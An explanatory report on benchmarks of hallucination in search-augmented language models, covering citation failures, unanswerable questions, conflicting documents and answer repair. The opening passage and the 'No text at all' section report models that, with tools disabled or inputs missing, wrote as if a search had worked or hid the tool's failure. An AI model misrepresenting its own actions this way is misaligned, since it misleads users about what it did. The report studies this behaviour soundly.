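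These figures all assume that the browsing tool works. OpenAI also gave its models tasks that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. It counted responses as deceptive if they misrepresented what the model had done or found, which happened in 61% of cases with o3 and 11% with GPT-5-thinking. A model that doesn't report the loss of its search tool may be worse than one that never had the tool, because the user has reason to think it looked something up.

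### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. The legal questions include old bar exam problems. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions come from guidelines such as those of NICE, the body that advises Britain's health service. In one programming question, the model must name five Scala libraries for a specialised networking task. A model that can list only three real ones may make up the other two.

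Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, another language model playing the user reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

For law, research and medicine, software extracts individual claims and their cited sources from the answers. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then searches the web for each source, in up to five rounds, and can download full web pages and PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real but doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

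The new judge uses the full text of each source. Earlier automatic judges received only search-engine snippets, so they could reject a true claim because the supporting sentence was in a table or a footnote. To check the new judge, two postgraduates annotated more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was real and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. The judge is therefore good, but it makes more mistakes than a careful reader on the harder decision, whether a source supports a claim. The check covered only one of the four subjects.

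Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge grades each one as a whole. An answer fails if it installs or imports a package that does not exist, or if it uses a function or argument that its package does not have.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation subjects and up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. They used all 200 programming conversations, which contain 600 answers. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of answers that failed.

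| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models on average, and it helped most where they did worst from memory. Even with search, nearly a third of the better model's output failed the test. The averages combine percentages of claims with percentages of whole answers. Excluding programming, search reduced the share of claims that failed from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

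In two of the eight comparisons, the rate was slightly higher with search. It rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Both rises are within the margin of error, so neither is good evidence that search did harm. Even if every claim were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points for legal cases and about 5 for programming, and the real margins are wider because claims from the same conversation tend to fail together. The amount of reasoning also made a bigger difference than search did. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The lack of any visible benefit from search for GPT-5.2-thinking on law does need explaining, since search helped so much on medicine and research.

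Only these two models have results both with and without search. The judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open models had no built-in search. Fan and colleagues tested 15 models or settings without search, and the average failure rate ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Among models from the same company, larger and newer ones did better.

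In conversations on subjects that need citations, both designs failed more often from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model reads its own earlier answers as part of its input and builds on their mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. In programming, failure rates fell, since those conversations tend to begin with a broad request and narrow to a single function. Most other tests ask only one question at a time and cannot detect either effect.

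### Invented sources and misreported ones

In HalluHard, a claim fails if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often claims failed each check as well as the overall failure rate. Subtracting the rate of invented sources from the overall rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Claims in research answers | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
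|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source invented or wrongly described | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Source real but does not support the claim | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Source real and supports the claim | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

Search eliminated about four-fifths of the invented sources for both models, as expected, because a model with search results in its input can copy a title and a link instead of composing them. Search helped less with real sources that did not support the claim (second row). GPT-5.2-thinking still attached such a source to 46% of its claims, almost the same share as without search, while Opus 4.5 halved its share.

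Among claims with a real source, search reduced the share that the source failed to support from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking stopped inventing sources, so it had many more real ones to misreport.

Fan and colleagues offer two reasons for the remaining failures. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model might know a paper's title and abstract and guess at the rest. Second, Claude cited far more encyclopedia pages, which are easy to read and report accurately, while GPT more often cited the research papers themselves. If the second explanation is right, some of Claude's advantage comes from choosing easier sources, and a specialist might prefer the original papers despite the higher failure rate.

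The remaining failures are also harder for a reader to catch. A reader who clicks on an invented reference finds nothing, but a real paper on the right subject looks convincing, and the reader has to read it to find out that it does not contain the claim.

### Does the demand for citations handicap memory?

On HalluHard, a true claim with a misremembered reference counts as a failure. This can seem unfair to a model without search, since few people could cite the right paper for every sentence they write from memory. The large gains from search on this test may come mostly from more accurate references.

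There is good evidence that models recall references much less reliably than ordinary facts. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* quotes the researcher Akari Asai on tests of literature reviews, in which GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o. In HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking without search failed on 87.3% of its claims about research papers, while OpenAI found errors in only 3.7% of the same model's claims in biographies. The two tests used different subjects and graders, but the gap is too wide to ignore. A figure of "60% hallucinations" does not mean that 60% of the model's statements are false.

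Programming offers one way to test the objection, because citations do not affect the grade. Search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate on programming but did not reduce that of Opus 4.5. The average for the two models fell from 29% to 22%, a much smaller gain than on research or medicine. This is consistent with the objection but does not settle it, because programming also depends less on obscure facts. Fan and colleagues point out that function names appear repeatedly on the web, whereas the details of a research paper may appear only in that paper.

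Another check counts only claims that cite a real source. The gap narrows for GPT-5.2-thinking, but both models still score higher with search, by 17 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and 50 for Opus 4.5. This check doesn't fully remove the disadvantage of citing from memory, since a model might remember a true finding but attach it to the wrong real paper.

OpenAI's biography test avoids this problem because the prompts didn't ask for sources and the grader checked claims against the whole web. Search still reduced errors there by about three-quarters. So although HalluHard's demand for citations inflates the failure rate of a model without search, search also reduces plain factual errors. These results don't show how much of Opus 4.5's 30-point improvement comes from facts and how much from references. The distinction may not matter much to a lawyer or doctor who has to check what the model writes,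 because a correct statement with a useless reference makes nearly as much work for them as a wrong one.

### Questions that have no answer

The tests so far use questions that have answers, but people also ask questions that nobody can answer yet, that are based on a mistake, or that are too vague to answer. A search engine will return pages for those too. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models can search for answers to such questions. Their dataset has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future or unsolved problems ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contain a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American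 state). For each of these three groups, the researchers chose answerable questions of similar length and meaning, so that a model could not tell the two kinds apart by their style.

Nine models answered all the questions with and without search. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two large Qwen models and several smaller open ones. With search on, a model could make up to ten searches of an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, all through the same retriever. Each model has two scores, the percentage of answerable questions it answered correctly and the percentage of unanswerable ones on which it abstained, by saying it did not know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

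Search raised the average score on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered it on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. With equal numbers of each, the overall share of correct responses rose by only about three points. The mix in a real product would depend on its users, but going by these averages, search increases the number of correct responses as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. A higher share would be unusual. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a confident answer about a drug interaction that nobody has studied might do more harm than failing to tell someone a footballer's birthplace.

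Most of the average loss in abstention came from one weak model, the small open Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, a loss of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Leaving out Hermes3-3B hardly changes the average gain on answerable questions, which is then 12.6 points. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and people agreed with its decisions 84% of the time, so a loss of two or three points could be partly an artifact of the grading.

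Better evidence for the effect comes from a test in which Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit on searches from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven, while its rate of correct abstention fell steadily throughout. A model that keeps searching for the winner of the 2030 World Cup will find pages about bids, hosts and qualifiers, and eventually something that looks like an answer. The researchers found that abstention improved substantially when the search results contained evidence that the question had no answer. This is hard to arrange in practice because few pages state obvious negatives, such as that tigers do not lay eggs.

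A model can fail to abstain without making a false statement. If it answers "Tbilisi" to the question about Georgia, it assumes the user means the country, which will be right for many users. Questions with missing information, such as this one, were by far the hardest group with or without search. Models abstained correctly on only 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. On questions with false assumptions, where a wrong answer is much more likely to mislead, the rates were 69.6% and 60.7%.

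These results seem to contradict *In RAG We Trust?*, in which a model given irrelevant passages abstained every time, but that model was instructed to answer only from the passages. A model that chooses its own searches can search again, or answer from memory when the search fails.

### The cost of a correct response

Xie and colleagues also measured how much computing each correct response required. Their measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is

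TPC = total of (tokens generated + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The weights reflect typical prices, since companies charge less for reading a token than for writing one and charge separately for each search. The result is therefore a price-weighted total, not the number of tokens the model used. For example, if each response generates 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and makes one search, the weighted total per response is 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000 tokens. If half of the responses are correct, TPC is 2,000.

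On average, search doubled TPC from 382 to 765, but the increase varied widely between models. TPC rose nearly fivefold, from 176 to 828, for GPT-4o-mini, which writes short answers. It rose only from 1,118 to 1,292 for Qwen3-235B-Think, which writes long chains of reasoning whether or not it searches. Search therefore adds proportionally less when a model's TPC is already high.

Some models made little use of the search tool. Mistral-Small-24B had a TPC of 330 with search on, and about 60% of its responses were correct, so it averaged about 200 per question. Each search adds 500, so it must have answered at least 60% of the questions without searching. Its accuracy on answerable questions still rose by 11 points. A model that chooses well when to search can have a much lower TPC than the average suggests.

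Xie and colleagues found little benefit from raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high. TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. OpenAI's deep research system, which conducts long investigations, reached a TPC of about 38,900, 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. It is meant for questions that need many sources, so short factual questions are a poor use of it, though people do ask them.

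The small models gained the most from search. With it, Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights and can run on a laptop, rose from 43.3% to 64.2% on answerable questions. This was higher than the score of any model tested without search, including Qwen models with 235 billion weights. For an operator who mainly needs short facts from Wikipedia, a good index can substitute for a much larger model.

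### Separate tests of memory and search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores the same models on answering from memory and with search, but uses different questions for each. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions to answer from memory, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as the month in which a European regulator gave a certain status to a drug identified only by a database number. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave. The table shows five of the 15 models. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of right answers and abstentions.

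| Model | Parametric: right | Parametric: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than twice as high on the Search set as on the Parametric set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on both, but these comparisons don't measure the effect of search because of how Cheng and colleagues chose the questions. For the Parametric set, Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered candidate questions using a search engine, and the researchers kept those whose answers had support in Wikipedia. They then discarded every question that any of five open models could answer from memory. The remaining questions are hard to answer from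 memory but, by design, easy to look up, so most models would probably score far higher on them with search than they did on the Search set.

The Search set went through nearly the opposite process. For one group of questions, people made sure that no single search would reveal the answer and that an early Gemini model failed even with search. For another, the researchers removed questions that Gemini could answer with standard search tools. Finally, they removed every question in the whole set that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. That model then scored 60.0% with search. Its score without search would be close to zero, but only because of the filter, so the difference doesn't show how much search helps on ordinary questions.

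The paper has one true comparison, and it shows a much smaller gain from search. On a group of two-step questions, before that last filter, the Gemini models available at the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. To answer such a question, a model has to work out who or what an indirect description refers to, then search for that and find the fact. A mistake at either step makes the answer wrong. SimpleQA questions, where search added 40 points, need only one step. The Gemini models were also older, and Gemini 3 Pro might do much better on the same questions.

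The leaderboard is more useful for comparing models with each other. The 15 models score between 15.7% and 76.4% from memory, and between 60.0% and 83.8% with search. Some models that do poorly from memory are very good at searching. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks tenth by accuracy from memory, but it makes fewer errors with search than Gemini 3 Pro, partly because it abstains more often. A closed-book score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model for a product with search.

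Models that searched more were not always more accurate here either. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got 67.3% right. This doesn't show that extra searches lower accuracy, because a weaker model may need more attempts to find the same page.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Models' memory has since improved, so a search tool has fewer gaps to fill for Claude Fable 5.1, which has 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, than for GPT-4o. The remaining gaps are probably still among facts that few people have written about. Results on FACTS Parametric are consistent with this. Cheng and colleagues built the test from questions that many people ask, choosing those on the least common topics, and most 2025 models answered fewer than half of them correctly.

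Fan and colleagues tested models with 350 short questions, 50 of each type, about obscure or invented things. For art and research, they used the same question templates for both. The obscure items were works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the invented ones were made-up artworks and paper titles. Models gave more false answers about the obscure items and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones.

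The researchers' explanation is that a model can often detect when a title has left no trace in its weights, as with an invented one, but an obscure real title leaves a faint trace, so the model recognises the name and guesses the details. They did not test this directly, but it fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

If this is correct, it is a problem for products that let the model decide when to search. Search would help most on questions whose answers the model has only partly learned, but partial knowledge can resemble full knowledge closely enough that the model skips the search. Better reasoning may reduce the problem. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning on than off, especially on obscure items. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend, so a reasoning model may still fail to detect when it needs to look something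 up.

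## Experiments on what models do with the text they are given

When a model with a search tool gives a wrong answer, either the search missed the right page or the model misused a page it found. Researchers can separate these causes by choosing the text the model is given. They can then directly measure the two error rates in the break-even formula, e1 when the text contains the answer and e0 when it doesn't. HalluHard suggested that e1 can be high, since GPT-5.2-thinking often cited real papers that did not support its claims, but in that test the model also had to find and open the papers.

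### The right document alone

The easiest case is a single document that contains everything the model needs. In FACTS Grounding, part of the leaderboard by Cheng and colleagues, a model receives a document and a request that calls for a long answer. Language models judge whether the document supports each answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that pass. The scores below come from version 2, which has better judges than the original.

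Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, and o4-mini lowest, at 29.3%. Even the best model failed on about a quarter of its answers, though it was given the right document. The scores are for whole answers, so the share of unsupported claims is probably much lower than the share of failed answers.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, against 69.6% for GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, about five points below its predecessor. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, which are about two points. A high score on Search did not guarantee a high score on Grounding. On the Search set, o3 got 74.8% right, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5, but it scored 36.2% on Grounding, against 62.1% for Opus. Both scores therefore matter to an operator choosing a model to answer questions about company documents.

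Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard for the narrower task of summarising one article. The current edition has more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). Vectara instructs each model to use only the article, infer nothing and keep the summary to a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

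When this edition launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long or difficult articles, such as the technical manual of an electronic device. They were also much higher than in the previous edition, which had 1,000 easier articles. The rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hard ones. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its main ranking includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

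The two leaderboards rank some models differently. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the top four on FACTS Grounding, but Gemini 3 Pro did not make Vectara's top 25. This may be partly because Vectara bans inference, so a reasoning model that works out something the article implies breaks the rule even if it is right. The leaderboards also use different judges, and the answers differ in length. A model has no single value of e1, even in this simplest case.

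### The right document among similar ones

Annual financial statements keep the same headings from year to year, and mostly only the numbers change. Sugue (2026) reported in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, written for IT Brief, that the AI company Seekr used US Treasury statements to test whether models confuse such documents. The table gives the accuracy of two open models from 2024 on 80 questions under three conditions.

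| Text supplied | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

In the second condition the correct statement was still there, so any extra errors happened after retrieval had succeeded. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and found that models sometimes took a figure from a neighbouring statement. A reader would have trouble noticing this, because the figure does appear in a Treasury document but is for the wrong year.

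With 80 questions, the drop amounts to eight answers for Llama and four for Qwen. Even if all four of Qwen's changed answers went from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. On the same assumption, the probability for Llama is about one in 128, which is stronger evidence of a real drop. This is a company's own study of one kind of document, and newer models may do better.

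The drop was much larger in the third condition, mostly because the search picked the wrong statement. If Llama still answered 85% correctly whenever it had the right statement, the search found that statement for at most 44% of the questions Llama answered. Embeddings do little to separate statements from different years, as with the February and July reports on Peru.

Look-alike documents therefore both lower the hit rate and raise e1. Llama's e1 tripled, from 5% to 15%. In the earlier example of well-known facts, where the model answered 5% of questions wrongly from memory, an e1 of 15% would make retrieval a bad choice at any hit rate. Leaving outdated versions of a document in an index creates the same conditions.

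### Part of the evidence

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted test questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them, then compared the responses of several models. With sufficient text, the models gave more correct answers, and when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient text, they abstained more often but also gave more wrong answers, which the smallest model, Gemma 27B, had particular trouble avoiding.

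The models still answered a large share of the questions correctly when the text was insufficient. A passage may supply part of what is needed and the model's memory the rest. A simple safeguard that blocks every answer the text does not fully support would therefore block correct answers along with wrong ones.

A model often has only part of the evidence it needs to answer a question with several steps. To answer "Where was the wife of this library's architect born?", it needs the architect's name, then his wife's name, then her birthplace. Lathkar argues in *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) that giving a model one correct intermediate fact can make it more confident in a wrong answer. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 160 three-step questions, each with retrieved passages and none, one, two or three of the correct intermediate facts.

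Lathkar first labelled the questions that a more elaborate system, which searches a graph of linked facts, answered better than the basic system. Software then rated how confident each of the basic system's answers sounded by counting hedging phrases and names. The results give the probability that a randomly chosen labelled question got a more confident answer from the basic system than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, so they are easy to misread as error rates. A result above 0.5 means that the basic system's answers tend to sound more confident on the labelled questions, while 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help identify those questions.

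| Correct facts added to the prompt | Measure |
|---|---|
| None, with passages | 0.613 |
| One, with passages | 0.656 |
| Two, with passages | 0.595 |
| Three, with passages | 0.536 |
| One, without passages | 0.534 |

The measure rose with the first fact and then fell. Without passages, its value with one fact was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Lathkar's explanation is that when one step is confirmed and the surrounding text looks relevant, the model fluently completes the rest of the chain from memory. If so, a system that searches step by step would be at greatest risk right after its first successful search.

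The evidence for this effect is weak. With 160 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the rise. The labels also stayed fixed as Lathkar added facts, so the experiment cannot show that wrong answers became more common. The rise appeared only on three-step questions. The measure barely moved on two-step questions and fell from 0.672 to 0.649 on four-step questions, where the paper's proposed law predicts a small rise. Llama-3.1-8B showed no rise after one fact either.

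The broader pattern has better support from a separate measurement on the same three-step questions, without added facts, where the value was 0.582 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.702 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.731 for Opus 4.6. On questions like these, a confident tone is a poor reason to trust an answer, perhaps especially from a stronger model. Lathkar also tried telling the model how many of the facts it had and asking it to express uncertainty about the rest. The paper reports a fall from 0.656 to 0.538, but the first figure is for Claude Sonnet and the second is for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's value without the instruction was 0.564, so most of the apparent improvement comes from switching models.

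### Documents that contradict the model's memory

The text supplied in the experiments so far was true, though not always useful, but retrieved pages can also be false. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that an earlier test, ClashEval, found that models can adopt a false statement from a document even when their own knowledge is correct. The paper's own experiments show how large this effect can be.

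Jin and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of questions. In three sets, the supplied passages included one that supported the right answer. In the other three, the text supported a false answer, for example because someone had swapped one name for another. The prompt warned that the text might be misleading and asked for the true answer if the text and world knowledge disagreed. The table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over the five models and the three sets in each group.

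| Method | Text supports the true answer | Text supports a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only, no text | 44% | 68% |
| Text, with a warning that it may mislead | 82% | 26% |
| Text, with the researchers' method | 78% | 60% |

True text nearly doubled accuracy, and false text cut it by more than half despite the warning. The most extreme result was from Qwen3-32B, which answered 84.6% of the questions in one set correctly from memory but only 10.0% after reading false text. Across all false-text questions, 58% of answers repeated the false claim. The warning had some effect, because when the prompt instead told the models to follow the text strictly, they gave the text's answer 81% of the time.

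No fixed rule can solve this problem. Suppose that a model's weights hold "Balcázar" as Peru's president and a retrieved page names somebody else. The page is right if it is a news report of the July inauguration, but memory is right if the page is a hoax from early June. In both cases, the model has a confident memory that conflicts with a clear statement on the page. A model that always follows the page will repeat the hoax, and one that always follows its memory will miss the inauguration, the kind of fact retrieval is meant to supply.

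To do better, the model needs information beyond the two conflicting claims, such as the page's date, its publisher or a second source. The right answer also depends on what the user is asking for. A tenant who asks what rent is written in the lease wants that figure, even if the landlord mistyped it, while one who asks what the rent should be under the local rent cap wants the lease checked against the cap.

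The best fixed rule depends on how often the documents are wrong. Based on the averages in the table, giving the model the text beats relying on memory when fewer than about 47% of the documents are false. Few corpora have that many false documents, so a product limited to one rule should usually follow its documents. The calculation is rough because the two groups contain different questions, and some are much easier to answer from memory than others.

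Jin and colleagues propose a method, intent-guided decoding, that decides case by case. It computes three sets of probabilities for the next token: one from the user's full prompt, one from a prompt that says to follow the text, and one from prompts that omit the text. It then combines them as

p(final) ∝ p(user) · (p(text) / p(memory))^λ

A positive λ shifts the answer towards the text and a negative λ towards memory. If the two sources give similar probabilities, λ is close to zero and the answer hardly changes. Otherwise, the sign and size of λ depend on how confident each source is, how reliable it appears, and whether the user has asked for the truth or for what the text says. A filter first checks for clear cases, and uses the memory answer outright if, among other conditions, the memory prompts make that answer at least three times as likely as the text's answer.

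This more than doubled accuracy on false text but lowered it by about four points on true text. By the same calculation as before, the method is worthwhile if more than about 10% of the documents are false. It requires running the model on five prompts, because it averages three versions of the memory prompt, and it needs token probabilities, which may not be available from a rented model.

A more serious limitation is the choice of questions. In all three sets with false text, the original fact was true, so trusting a confident memory was the right policy. None of the sets tests a document newer than the model. Given such a document, a method that overrides the text when memory is confident could replace the document's "Fujimori" with a remembered "Balcázar", and the error would look like resistance to misinformation. Until someone tests the method on real updates, it suits questions about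 settled facts better than questions about current ones.

### No text at all

A search can also return nothing because the tool is down. The model can then say so, answer from memory with a warning, or write as if the search had worked. In the 2025 tests with broken tools, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5-thinking's. In another test, OpenAI asked questions about charts but left out the images, and classed 87% of o3's responses and 9% of GPT-5-thinking's as deceptive. Both tests resembled GPT-5-thinking's training, in which OpenAI gave it tasks with disabled tools or missing inputs, such as an image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

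OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the failure rate was 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With simulated time limits between four minutes and a year, Astra's rate ranged from 2.5% to 3.3%.

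A model that answers from memory without saying so fails the test even if every word is true, so these figures are not rates of fabrication. The Astra test also differs from the one for GPT-5, so the figures do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than the older model. Details of the test can change the comparison even between the same two models. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's, while the later figures imply a ratio of nearly fifty. OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so its products may do better.

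A broken search tool is easier to deal with than false or partial text, because the software around the model detects the failure. An operator can set that software to display a notice without relying on the model.

### Checking and repairing answers

Models make unsupported claims even with good documents, so some systems check each answer before the user sees it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to handle a claim that fails the check: delete it, replace it with the closest passage from the source, or have a model rewrite it.

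The study used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims with a probability below 50% went to repair. A replacement or rewrite was kept only if it introduced no number, date or name missing from the source and the verifier accepted it.

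In one answer, a claim gave the date of a woman's arrest and the 15 years in prison she could face. The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while replacement and rewriting kept the prison term. In another answer, a claim described a restaurant's atmosphere as classy and casual. Replacement swapped it for a complaint about the menu, which was faithful to the source but not about the atmosphere.

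The rewriting policy deleted more claims than it rewrote. Of the 3,014 claims that failed the check, the system accepted rewrites for 913 and substituted source text for 459. It deleted the other 1,642 because nothing it tried passed the checks. On average, the rewriting policy kept 80% of an answer's text, compared with 64% for deletion alone.

The check also sent many sound claims to repair. The researchers could match most of the claims to human annotations, and among those, the verifier caught 86% of the unsupported ones. But annotators had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which people had found no errors, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed. Another 203 faulty answers went unrepaired because the first detector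 had missed them.

Three language models then judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of the 916 answers in which each judge found unsupported content.

| Judge | No repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three rank the policies in the same order, with deletion best and rewriting last. This order follows partly from the scoring, since an answer with less text has less to get wrong and an empty answer would score perfectly. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful. Deletion might suit a bank answering questions about its fees better than a student who wants an explanation.

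### Training a model to abstain

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, tried to prevent unsupported claims by training small models to answer when the passages contained the answer and to decline when they did not. They used facts that entered Wikipedia after 23 May 2024, too late to be in the training data of the models they tested. For each question, they built one prompt with the crucial passage and one with only similar passages, so the two differed little except in whether they contained the answer.

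The researchers attached a small network to Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, to read its internal activations and predict, for each token, whether the source supports it. They then trained this detector and the language model together, so the model also learned from the detector's mistakes. The share of responses containing hallucinations fell from 57% to 13%. The model declined to answer 45% of the prompts, close to the ideal of 50%, since half had no answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did not achieve this, and it raised the hallucination rate on questions the passages did answer.

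Only operators with access to the weights can use this training, and the model tested was so weak that it had a lot of room to improve. The test also understated what a model usually loses by abstaining, because the facts were too new for this one to know and it lost nothing by declining to answer when the passages were insufficient. In *Sufficient Context*, models answered many questions correctly with insufficient text. A product that handles ordinary questions would lose some of those correct answers if its model were trained this way.

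### How far to trust automatic judges

In the repair experiment, three automatic judges scored the same answers with the same prompt and put the benefit of rewriting at 28.4, 20.9 and 1.5 percentage points. Nearly every hallucination rate in this section also comes from an automatic judge, as do those in HalluHard and OpenAI's tests of long answers, so interpreting them requires understanding how a judge can distort a result.

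Let r be the true share of faulty answers. Let s be the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and f the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. The judged rate is then

j = s · r + f · (1 − r)

If an improvement lowers r by some amount, the judged rate falls by only (s − f) times that amount. It falls by the full amount if the judge is perfect (s = 1, f = 0), and not at all if the judge flags everything (s = f = 1).

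Mulakkayala and colleagues had human labels for the unrepaired answers, so s and f can be calculated. All three judges flagged at least 94% of the faulty answers, but Qwen also flagged 74% of the sound ones, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. The difference between the two rates, s − f, is about 0.24 for Qwen, 0.16 for Llama and 0.02 for Gemma. The same real improvement would therefore appear more than ten times as large when measured with Qwen as with Gemma.

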